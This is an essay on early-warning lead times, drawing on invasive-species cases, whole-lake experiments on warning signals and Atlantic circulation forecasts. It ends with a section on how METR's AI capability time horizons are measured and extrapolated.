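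The American federal quarantine began in 2003. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which ran it, ended it with a rule that took effect on 14 January 2021. APHIS's *Questions and Answers* says that the beetle had reached 35 states and the District of Columbia and that the quarantine had been "unsuccessful at stopping the spread". Its *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) adds that there were likely more infestations not yet detected. The agency wanted to spend the money on rearing and releasing tiny parasitic wasps that can reduce the beetle's numbers but will not eliminate it.

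The quarantine failed to stop the beetle, but it may still have slowed its spread, which would have helped towns the beetle had not yet reached. But inspectors can check only a small share of the firewood people carry in their cars, and a single infested load can start a colony well beyond the regulated area.

Connecticut had better warning than Michigan, thanks to a native wasp that hunts the borer and related beetles to feed its young. Researchers can sample the local beetles by collecting the wasps' prey at their nests, without cutting into trees. *Temporal and spatial dynamics of the emerald ash borer invasion in Connecticut* reports that the wasp provided the state's first detection, in 2012, and the first in 99 towns. At the sites studied, the borer's share of the wasps' catch peaked about four years after the borer first appeared.

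This did not keep the beetle out of Connecticut, where it has now reached 166 of 169 towns. According to *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding approach*, the beetle often kills more than 99 percent of the ashes in a place within 6 to 10 years of arriving, and it costs American local governments about $850 million a year in removing, replacing and treating trees. The warning was useful locally, because a town that learns of the beetle early can choose which trees to treat with insecticide and spread the felling over several budgets. It was too late to eradicate the beetle before anyone in North America knew it was there, but there were still some years left to save selected street trees.

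### Plants that wait a century

Many invasive species stay scarce for much longer than a decade before they begin to spread. Ecologists call this period the lag phase.

The best-known figures come from Kowarik's *Time lags in biological invasions with regard to the success and failure of alien species* (1995), which compares when 184 foreign tree and shrub species first arrived in the German region of Brandenburg with when they began to spread on their own. The average gap was 147 years, with 131 for shrubs and 170 for trees. These averages exclude species that had not yet begun to spread.

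Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, separates the delay that any growing population shows from delays that need a further cause. If a tree species takes 20 years to double its numbers, 147 years allows just over seven doublings, enough to turn one tree into about 160. On this account, we would expect a longer wait for trees than for shrubs, because trees usually take longer to produce seed.

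In other cases, a species spreads only after something that held it back changes. The climate may warm, or people may clear land where it can grow. Ornamental figs grew in Florida's gardens for decades without spreading because they could not set seed until the wasps that pollinate them arrived. A species may also adapt to its new home, sometimes with the help of genes from plants that people introduce later.

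These explanations have different consequences for early warning. If the population has been doubling steadily, a careful count can reveal the doubling time, and the lead-time formula applies. If the lack of a pollinator or cold winters have been limiting its growth, fifty years of harmless behaviour are almost no help in predicting the next year. A forecaster would do better to ask what is holding the species back and whether that is about to change.

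Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, object that some lags are artefacts of how records accumulate. Researchers usually reconstruct an invasion from dated plant specimens in museum collections, and the number of specimens depends on how much people collect as well as on how many plants there are. Suppose a plant starts with one individual and doubles every ten years, and collectors pick up one specimen per thousand plants each decade. On average, it would take about 90 years for the museum to get its first specimen. Over the next four decades the total would rise to about 16. The plant would seem to have lain dormant for a long time and then exploded, although its growth rate never changed. A burst of interest in collecting weeds would produce the same pattern even if the plant were not spreading.

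This objection is a good reason to distrust the exact length of any single lag, especially any date for when the plant "took off". It weakens the practical lesson less, because an observer with only the museum's records would still have had no sign of the plant for 90 years, whatever the plant was doing. If anything, the objection makes scarcity less reassuring, since a rare plant that botanists describe as dormant may already be growing as fast as it ever will.

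### Invasion debt

If introduced species take decades to cause damage, then much of today's damage comes from species imported decades ago, and the species arriving now have yet to cause theirs. Ecologists call the damage still to come an invasion debt.

Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*. For 28 European countries, they counted the alien species established in the wild in ten groups, from mosses and fungi to fish and mammals. The counts fitted measures of wealth, trade and population density from 1900 better than those from 2000, although most of the species had arrived after 1950. Birds and insects were more closely tied to recent conditions, which Essl and colleagues attribute to these animals' ability to travel. The ash borer, which needed about a decade, fits that pattern better than Brandenburg's trees do.

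The evidence is indirect. Countries that were rich and open to trade in 1900 differ from the others in many ways, and 28 countries are too few to separate the effects of those differences. Essl and colleagues also compared countries at one moment and did not follow individual species. Still, the result agrees with what Kowarik found by a completely different method, and it is hard to explain if species establish themselves soon after the trade that brings them.

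An invasion debt is a vulnerability indicator, like the credit-to-GDP gap, and it also delays the visible results of prevention. A country that tightened its import rules tomorrow could still see new invasions for decades from plants already in its gardens, and might wrongly conclude that the rules had failed.

### Caulerpa at Monaco

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a bright green tropical seaweed that looks good in an aquarium. The strain that invaded the Mediterranean tolerates cool water and regrows from small fragments, so an anchor that tears through a patch can start new ones elsewhere.

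In 1984 a patch of about one square metre was growing on the seabed below Monaco's Oceanographic Museum. By 1989 it had grown to about a hectare. A survey by the French biologist Alexandre Meinesz and his colleagues found that by the end of 2000 the seaweed had affected about 131 square kilometres along the coasts of six countries. The early growth amounts to 13 doublings in five years, or one every four and a half months. The next 14 doublings or so took about eleven years, or ten months each. (The last figure includes seabed with only scattered plants, so growth probably slowed by more than this suggests.)

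A diver could have removed the original patch of Caulerpa in a day. Instead, scientists and officials spent years disputing where the seaweed had come from and how much harm it would do, and by the time they took it seriously, nobody could remove it.

### Seventeen days in California

On 12 June 2000, divers were mapping eelgrass in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, for a power plant. Their leader saw a plant that did not belong there and told the state's agriculture department. Anderson describes the response in *California’s reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (2005). He was a government weed scientist who took part in it, so his favourable view should be discounted somewhat, but the dates are clear.

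| Event | Date | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies meet and agree to eradicate | 15 and 18 June 2000 | 3 to 6 days |
| First treatment | 29 June 2000 | 17 days |
| Last plant found in the lagoon | September 2002 | 27 months |
| Eradication announced | July 2006 | 6 years |

The agencies set their goal before they knew how to achieve it. They tested five chemicals on the seaweed in small containers, and only household bleach did obvious damage within hours. When they tried dredging, it stirred up so much sediment that the divers could not see. In the end, the divers covered each colony with black plastic sheeting, sealed the edges with bags of gravel and put chlorine underneath. In July they found a second infestation, in Huntington Harbour near Los Angeles, and treated it in much the same way.

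Experts were far from sure this would work. Early on, some scientists wanted to study how the seaweed grew in California before anyone tried to kill it. When the state polled an eleven-member review panel in January 2002, six members put the chance of eradication below 50 percent and five put it at around 80 percent.

Most of the six years went into checking that the seaweed was gone. Divers swam along lines about a metre apart, looking for fragments a few centimetres long in murky water. To measure how much the divers missed, the project team hid plastic seaweed without telling them where, and they found between 30 and 80 percent of it in a single pass. If passes are independent, the chance of having missed any particular plant falls below 1 percent after three clean surveys at the 80 percent rate, or thirteen at the 30 percent rate. The whole project, run by a group of agencies and local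 organisations called the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, cost more than seven million dollars (SCCAT, 2021).

### Early detection or a settled plan?

California succeeded partly because it found Caulerpa early and partly because the Mediterranean had already had a bad experience with it. We can roughly estimate from the dates how much each factor contributed.

The seaweed already covered about 1,000 square metres when the divers found it (Raloff, in Science News, gives 1,500). At the early Mediterranean pace, it would have taken nearly four years to grow to that size from one square metre, so it could have been found earlier. Monaco's patch was a thousand times smaller when people first saw it, which gave Monaco ten doublings, or almost four years, of additional lead time. Monaco still failed to contain it, so early detection was not enough.

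The Mediterranean example changed the decision. The American government had listed the strain as a noxious weed in 1999, and Meinesz's book *Killer Algae*, which describes the consequences of doing nothing, had come out in English shortly before the discovery. Anderson believes this awareness probably saved "weeks to months". Saving weeks would have made little difference to the seaweed's size, because with a doubling time of four and a half months it grows by about 9 percent in 17 days and by less than 60 percent in three months. But delay also risked letting it spread, since the lagoon opens onto the Pacific and people rode jet skis over the infested part. On any day, a single fragment could have reached the coast and might have made the seaweed impossible to eradicate.

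However, the example may have saved more than weeks. Anderson contrasts the seaweed with the northern pike, a predatory fish that appeared in California's Lake Davis in the 1990s. The state poisoned the lake in 1997 and faced lawsuits, public fury and more than $9 million in settlements. It brought the affected residents into the planning only in 1999, nearly four years after its own scientists had clearly understood the threat, and the pike were still there when Anderson wrote. In four years, 1,000 square metres of *Caulerpa* would have grown to about 160 hectares at the early Mediterranean pace, slightly more than the entire lagoon. At the later, slower pace it would have reached about 3 hectares, some thirty times the area that the divers had to treat.

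Luck also helped, and a state would take a considerable risk by relying on it again. No emergency fund or response team existed in June 2000, but the divers happened to be in the water already and stayed to do the work. An official at the regional water board had the idea of treating the seaweed as an oil spill, which released $100,000 almost at once and removed legal obstacles to the permits. The power company also contributed.

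The sites were also favourable, because both infestations were in sheltered, mostly enclosed water. The black-striped mussel was in similar water when biologists found it in 1999 in a 12.5-hectare bay at Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of its arrival. The authorities closed the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel disappeared. Plastic sheets and bleach would have been of little use on an open coast.

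Nobody knows how bad the Californian invasion would have become. Raloff quotes a federal official who said it would have "irreversibly changed" the near-shore ecosystem. That was probably too confident, since the seaweed later declined along parts of the French and Italian coasts even though nobody had eradicated it. But officials in 2000 could not have foreseen that decline, and seven million dollars was a modest price for avoiding even a temporary invasion like the one in the Mediterranean.

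The team still exists and no longer improvises its methods. Dawson (2024) describes its shared rules for surveys and for deciding when an infestation is gone, and lists responses to new finds in Newport Bay in 2021 and San Diego Bay in 2023. The Newport find, of a related species, was at China Cove. A risk model had placed that site in its highest category in 2006, fifteen years earlier, but did not predict when an infestation would occur. DNA tests of the water do not yet detect this species, so divers still have to look for it.

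### Infested area and the odds of eradication

The ash borer and the seaweed differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the outcomes depended on the size of the infestation. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, analysed a larger set of cases, 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate since 1972. An infestation counted as eradicated after three consecutive years without a plant.

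The last column of the table gives the lead time for each area if the infested area doubles every year and eradication stops being realistic at 1,000 hectares, the limit Rejmánek and Pitcairn suggest for a realistic budget.

| Area when first measured (hectares) | Eradicated | Average work on those eradicated | Years until 1,000 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 of 15 | 63 hours | More than 13 |
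| 0.1 to 1 | 3 of 7 | 180 hours | 10 to 13 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 of 14 | 1,496 hours | 3 to 10 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 of 13 | 1,845 hours | 0 to 3 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 of 4 | None eradicated | None |

At the paper's estimate of $96 per hour of work, a successful eradication cost about $6,000 on average for one of the smallest infestations and about $177,000 for one of the largest. Work on the four infestations above 1,000 hectares had taken an average of 42,751 hours each, or about $4.1 million, and was still under way.

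If a department takes three years to find the money, get access to the land and bring in enough workers, an infestation found at 1 hectare leaves a margin of seven years, and one found at 100 hectares leaves about four months. The odds of success fall well before the infestation reaches the limit, so a department that used its whole margin would lose most of its chance of eradication. Panetta and Timmins suggest in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* that the limit may be ten times lower in natural ecosystems, which would take 3.3 years off every lead time in the table.

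The table probably exaggerates how much size matters. The department was still working on the infestations it had not eradicated. Some of those projects may have succeeded later, and large projects take longer to finish. The table also gives the whole area over which plants were scattered, which workers had to search. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, less than one hectare needed treatment. A few plants spread over a large area may be easier to eradicate than a dense stand on a smaller one.

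Some programmes have made good progress against infestations far above the limit. Australia removed the weed *Bassia scoparia*, which had infested 3,277 hectares, from 98 percent of the properties where it was known to grow. The work took about 15,500 hours over eight years. In the Carolinas, an American programme reduced the parasitic witchweed from 2 million hectares to 2,800 hectares of very light growth. That took 45 years and more than $250 million.

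Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns against Alien Species?*, looked at 173 campaigns around the world, mostly against plant diseases and insects or other invertebrates. About half succeeded. The success rate was 66.7 percent where the infested area was below 4,905 hectares and 32.5 percent where it was larger. The exact threshold means little, because an algorithm chose it for how well it divided these campaigns. The infested area was also not recorded for 73 of them. Still, the pattern is in the same direction as for the Californian weeds.

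Their results on speed are mixed. Campaigns that began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection were more likely to succeed. Among campaigns against infestations above the size threshold, 46.6 percent of those that started within 11 months of noticing the problem succeeded, compared with 15.2 percent of those that started later. But the same group's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns found that only the extent of the infestation mattered significantly, not reaction time. Both findings can hold if acting early helps mainly by keeping the infestation small, because an analysis that accounts for area has then already accounted for much of the benefit of speed.

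By any of these standards, the ash borer was beyond eradication when people found it. A circle of 1,000 hectares has a radius of 1.8 kilometres, and the front of dying trees covered that distance in less than six months, even at its slower early speed. An expert who had recognised the beetle in the first dead ash in 1997 would have had at most half a year to act, and probably no time at all, because the beetles had already spent years spreading to trees that still looked healthy.

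## Lake experiments on statistical warning signals

In some systems, nothing visibly grows before the damage begins. A lake can take in fertiliser from nearby farms for years and stay clear, then turn green with algae within a few weeks. Some ecologists therefore study a system's fluctuations as well as its average level. In theory, the fluctuations change as the system loses resilience, its ability to recover from a disturbance.

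### Critical slowing down

When someone keeps bumping a bowl with a marble in it, the marble rolls back to the centre quickly if the bowl is steep and slowly if it is shallow. In the shallow bowl, the marble is often still off-centre when the next bump comes, so it wanders further.

In the simplest mathematical version, a system returns to equilibrium at a rate λ while random shocks of size σ push it away. In each unit of time the shocks add σ² to the variance (the average squared distance from equilibrium), and the return removes 2λ times the variance. The two balance when

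variance = σ²/2λ

After one time step, a fraction e^(−λ) of a disturbance remains, where λ is the recovery rate. This fraction is also the correlation between one measurement and the next. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, even though the shocks are no bigger. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

The recovery rate falls as an outside driver, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake, approaches the tipping point, the level at which the equilibrium disappears. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the standard model of a tipping point, in which the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the driver's remaining distance from that point. The table applies this rule to a driver that moves at a steady pace and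 reaches the tipping point in 100 years.

| Years left | Recovery rate λ | Variance compared with the start | Correlation between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 times | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 times | 0.90 |

The variance takes 75 years to double and completes its tenfold rise only a year before the end. So most of this signal's growth also comes late, even though the driver changes at a constant rate.

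Measuring the variance also takes time. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of the true value, is about √(2/λT) for a record of length T. If λ is 0.5 a day, the error is 38 percent with 28 days of data and 10 percent with 400 days. The formula does not include the interval between readings. Once readings are closer together than the system's recovery time, more readings add almost nothing, because each one mostly repeats the last.

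### Predators in Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in northern Michigan. The team gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. With fewer small fish in open water, larger zooplankton thrive and eat more algae. The populations swing up and down until the food web settles into a new state.

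Paul Lake, on the other side of an earthen dike, served as the control. It had the same weather and a food web already dominated by bass. Peter Lake began with about 39 adult bass. The team added 12 on 11 July 2008, 15 on 18 June 2009 and 15 on 22 July 2009. Each summer from 2008 to 2010, they took daily water samples from both lakes to measure chlorophyll, a proxy for the amount of algae, while floating sensors took readings every five minutes. They calculated the warning statistics for the daily samples each day, using a window of the previous 28 days. They also tried other window lengths, and those shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results.

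In Peter Lake, the recovery rate was close to zero from about 4 to 29 July 2009 and again in the first part of the 2010 season. Variance was high for most of 2009. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) reports no warnings in the control lake. The number of small fish in Peter Lake did not fall to Paul Lake's level until about 18 August 2010, so the signal came about 13 months before the transition was complete.

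Those 13 months run to the end of the transition, not to the last moment when someone could have stopped it, so they are not quite a lead time. By late August 2009, Peter Lake held about 1,281 young bass, which would keep growing and eating small fish even if nobody added more. Carpenter and colleagues write that the experiment was not designed to test whether an intervention could have reversed the change.

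They also chose conditions that favoured detection. The driver changed slowly, they knew what it was, and they had a nearly identical lake for comparison. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which Carpenter concedes may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Stopping a bloom

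A later experiment in the same lake tested whether acting on the signal could prevent the harm. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), by a team led by Michael Pace, compared three lakes. Peter Lake received extra nutrients until the warning statistics crossed boundaries the team had set in advance. A second lake received nutrients throughout, and a third received none.

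Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019) report in *Long-term studies and reproducibility* that in June 2015 the team added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, ten times the natural supply, along with nitrogen. That is only about 81 grams of phosphorus a day for the whole lake. They stopped on 30 June, after 28 days. Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH then fell rapidly to levels like those in the lake without added nutrients, while the continuously enriched lake had a large bloom.

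*Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) quotes Pace as saying the system detected warnings "more than two weeks prior to the bloom". Measurements in this series of experiments were as frequent as in the bass study. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) describes sensor readings every five minutes, daily pigment samples and 28-day windows.

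A false alarm in Peter Lake in 2015 is unlikely, because algae were already growing well when the team stopped adding nutrients. Chlorophyll had averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre by then, compared with 1.7 to 9.7 in most years without added nutrients. The lake might still not have had a bloom. In 2014 it received the same daily dose for 87 days and the algae responded weakly, probably because unusually dark water let in less light. One lake in one summer also cannot show how often such an intervention would succeed.

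*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six whole-lake nutrient experiments, five of which led to blooms. Warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead. At least one indicator signalled the peak in advance in all but one instance, and bigger blooms produced more signals. One day is enough time to close a beach, but even 61 days would be too short to change how farmers upstream use fertiliser.

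Pace's team could respond with almost no delay because they had agreed on the trigger beforehand and controlled the nutrient supply themselves. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) models a lake fishery whose managers have less control. The fishery could collapse either from too much angling, which managers can cut quickly, or from shoreline building, which removes fish habitat and can be reversed only gradually. Large increases in the warning statistics appeared only once the collapse had begun. Managers could sometimes still prevent it by cutting angling sharply, but with shoreline building they had to act long before a clear signal appeared. Pace draws a similar conclusion from his own experiment, telling Samarrai that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

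### False alarms and missed signals

The chance that a warning is right depends partly on how common blooms are, just as the reliability of warnings from the credit-to-GDP gap depends partly on how common banking crises are. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* found that alarms based on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it was not. If a lake has a 10 percent chance of heading towards a bloom, an alarm raises that chance to 22 percent at the lower ratio and 48 percent at the higher one.

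Correlation between successive measurements did worse than variance. It did not give more true alarms than false ones for any variable in the study. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also find that variance works better. In their Atlantic model, when 50 years of data are enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in correlation takes about 75 years of data.

Gsell (2016) tested four of the indicators on long records from natural freshwater ecosystems that had changed abruptly. Signals appeared before most of the changes, some well ahead, but the four indicators seldom agreed, so a lake manager following one might have received a warning when another showed none.

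Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions*, measured the trade-off between missed signals and false alarms. They simulated the same system with and without an approaching tipping point and compared the statistics. The common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. A more specific statistical model of the system did better, but building one requires some knowledge of how the system works.

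*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, published the same year, showed that studying only systems that collapsed makes the indicators look better than they are. Suppose that ten of 1,000 lakes under constant conditions collapse through a run of bad luck. Their records will tend to show rising variance and correlation, because such a run looks much like a slow drift away from equilibrium. Someone who examined only those ten lakes would conclude that the indicators had detected a loss of resilience, although no lake had moved closer to a tipping point. The Peter Lake experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose the lakes before anything happened. Studies of historical collapses are much more prone to it.

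### Transitions without warning

Critical slowing down precedes one kind of tipping, in which a driver slowly weakens an equilibrium until it disappears. *Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) distinguishes this from two other kinds. In noise-induced tipping, a large enough shock throws the system out of a state that was still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up with its moving equilibrium, though the system would have survived the same total change at a slower pace. Both of these can happen without much slowing down beforehand.

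*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that the usual indicators in a complex system may appear only very close to the tipping point, even when the system tips through the ordinary slow mechanism. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes pairs of systems in which one drives the other. If the driven system is about to tip, measurements of the driving system may show no sign of it.

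Measuring many places at once can help when the driver changes quickly, as in a forest under rapid climate change, because it takes less time than collecting a long record. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that variance and correlation between places rose across a lake before a bloom that researchers had induced, with no comparable change in an unenriched lake. Clarke (2026) found in a theoretical study that such spatial signals disappear when the parts of a system are strongly connected, while signals over time remain reliable if the driver changes slowly compared with the system.

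Steady exponential growth need not slow down in this sense, because it has no equilibrium to return to. If cases of a disease double every 3 days and chance adds 10 percent to them, the extra cases also double every 3 days, so the total stays 10 percent higher than it would have been. The growth rate can stay constant until the harm occurs.

Slowing down can still occur before such growth starts. While the reproduction number R is below one, each imported case starts a chain of infections that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first. That is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. A health agency in a country where measles vaccination is falling could therefore see outbreaks get longer and larger before a self-sustaining epidemic is possible. Once R passes one, this warning period is over and the lead-time formula applies.

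The method therefore suits systems that a slow driver is pushing away from a long-standing equilibrium, if someone has measured them closely for long enough. Peter Lake met those conditions. A seaweed patch that doubles every few months does not, and neither does an AI time horizon that grows at a steady exponential rate. (Banking is an awkward case, since long periods of calm preceded crises there.)

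### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, the climate around the North Atlantic would change severely. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, so researchers need a proxy for a longer record.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen took sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the average global warming. Variance and correlation in this record rose above their earlier range around 1970 and stayed there. They fitted the tipping-point model to the record and extrapolated, estimating with 95 percent confidence that the tipping point falls between 2037 and 2109 if emissions continue on their current path. In their preprint three months earlier, they had estimated 2034 to 2128.

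At the end of 2026, the published range leaves about 10 to 82 years. If cutting emissions and waiting for the ocean to respond takes 30 years in total (an invented figure), the usable margin is between minus 20 and 52 years.

The method also shortens the warning it gives. With the paper's best estimates and a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes reliably detectable about 59 years before the tipping point. But each value describes the middle of its window, so the analyst has to wait another 25 years for the window to close, which leaves about 34 years. In the last 20 or so of those years, a random fluctuation may well tip the circulation before the driver does.

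Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that even if the Atlantic overturning circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it, the uncertainties are too large to extrapolate a date from historical data. One problem is that the coverage of ocean measurements has changed since the nineteenth century and researchers have had to fill the gaps, so the variance of the record can change because the measurements changed. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) notes that some parts of the North Atlantic show warning signals while variability has fallen in places nearby, and that scientists still debate how well surface temperatures represent the circulation.

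This objection casts more doubt on the predicted date of a collapse than on the danger of one. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the view that a tipping point is getting closer. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) also supports this view, but its authors distrust the usual statistics because the results from their simulated collapse depended on which years they analysed. They propose monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across its southern boundary in the Atlantic. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have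 recorded a northward trend since 1993, but no such jump.

Climate models give more reason for doubt. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) used 34 models to simulate extreme greenhouse-gas increases or large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened, but in every model winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface and prevented a complete collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen object that climate models tend to make the circulation too stable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers a collapse this century very unlikely, but has medium confidence in that view, down from high confidence in earlier assessments.

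Simulations also indicate how much data a reliable warning would need. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) got up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) simulated 50,000 collapses caused by a mixture of slow forcing, fast forcing and noise, and found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Until shortly before the collapse, runs that would collapse looked statistically like runs that would not.

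Machine learning may extract more information from short records. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024), Panahi, Kong and colleagues trained a system that puts a possible collapse between 2040 and 2065. This window is much narrower than Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's, but nobody can yet check whether it is more accurate. A newer detector, TipPFN, uses a short, noisy series of measurements to estimate how close a system is to tipping. According to *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical statistics and other machine-learning methods in 13 of 14 test systems from climate, engineering and biology. Such detectors could help most with fast or noise-driven transitions, where the classical statistics are weakest.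 For the Atlantic, however, they have to be trained mainly on simulations, which give conflicting results about whether the circulation can collapse at all.

The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) cites models in which the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) begins to collapse at about 2.5°C of warming, compared with an earlier estimate of 4°C. Warming could reach 2.5°C around 2060 if it continues at about 0.29°C per decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36. If the rate itself can tip the circulation, it might collapse with little of the critical slowing down that the statistics are meant to detect. In that case, slower warming would directly reduce the danger and also give people more time to respond.

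## AI capability tests that reach their ceiling

AI researchers can measure what concerns them more directly than ecologists, who have to infer a lake's hidden loss of resilience from its fluctuations. The researchers give a model tasks and count how many it completes. These tests can give early warning, because a model usually has to have a harmful capability before it can do harm or help someone else do it. But every test has a hardest task, and as models approach it, a strong model and a much stronger one get nearly the same score. The test therefore becomes less precise just as its results start to matter most. When a test saturates in this way, the models may still be improving as fast as ever.

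### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR developed the time horizon partly because ordinary benchmarks reach their ceilings one after another and their percentages cannot be compared. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks tasks by how long they take people. Its 170 tasks range from picking out a script from four file names, which takes three seconds, to software projects that take 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times on each one became its length. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

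Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. If t is the length of a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls, the curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those for 50 percent. If five is typical, β is about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour horizon should then complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of 50-hour tasks.

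The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also cautions that a 50 percent success rate does not mean an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

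### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which suggested that growth was speeding up. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

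These figures cover different periods and tasks, so they don't show a smooth acceleration. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, and most of that drop came from changing the tasks. Still, Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models on METR's measure and two other measures. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

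At the old rate, models would take 21 months to reach eight times the current horizon. At the new one, they would take 11.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest measured horizon on METR's tasks would be at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and set her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

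The table shows how much such a forecast depends on the choice of trend. It extrapolates METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 from 14 January to 31 December.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 21 hours | 131 days | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 45 hours | 89 days | 83 hours |

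Cotra's range fits the old tasks well. METR published the new tasks two weeks later, and with them the same calculation could give a result twice her 80th percentile.

In February, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Half the doublings Cotra had expected in a year had happened in about five weeks. But the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at November's rate. Opus 4.6 might have been barely ahead of its predecessor or already far past the level Cotra expected in December.

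### Why the interval widens

A test can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. By February, few such tasks were left. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the test that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

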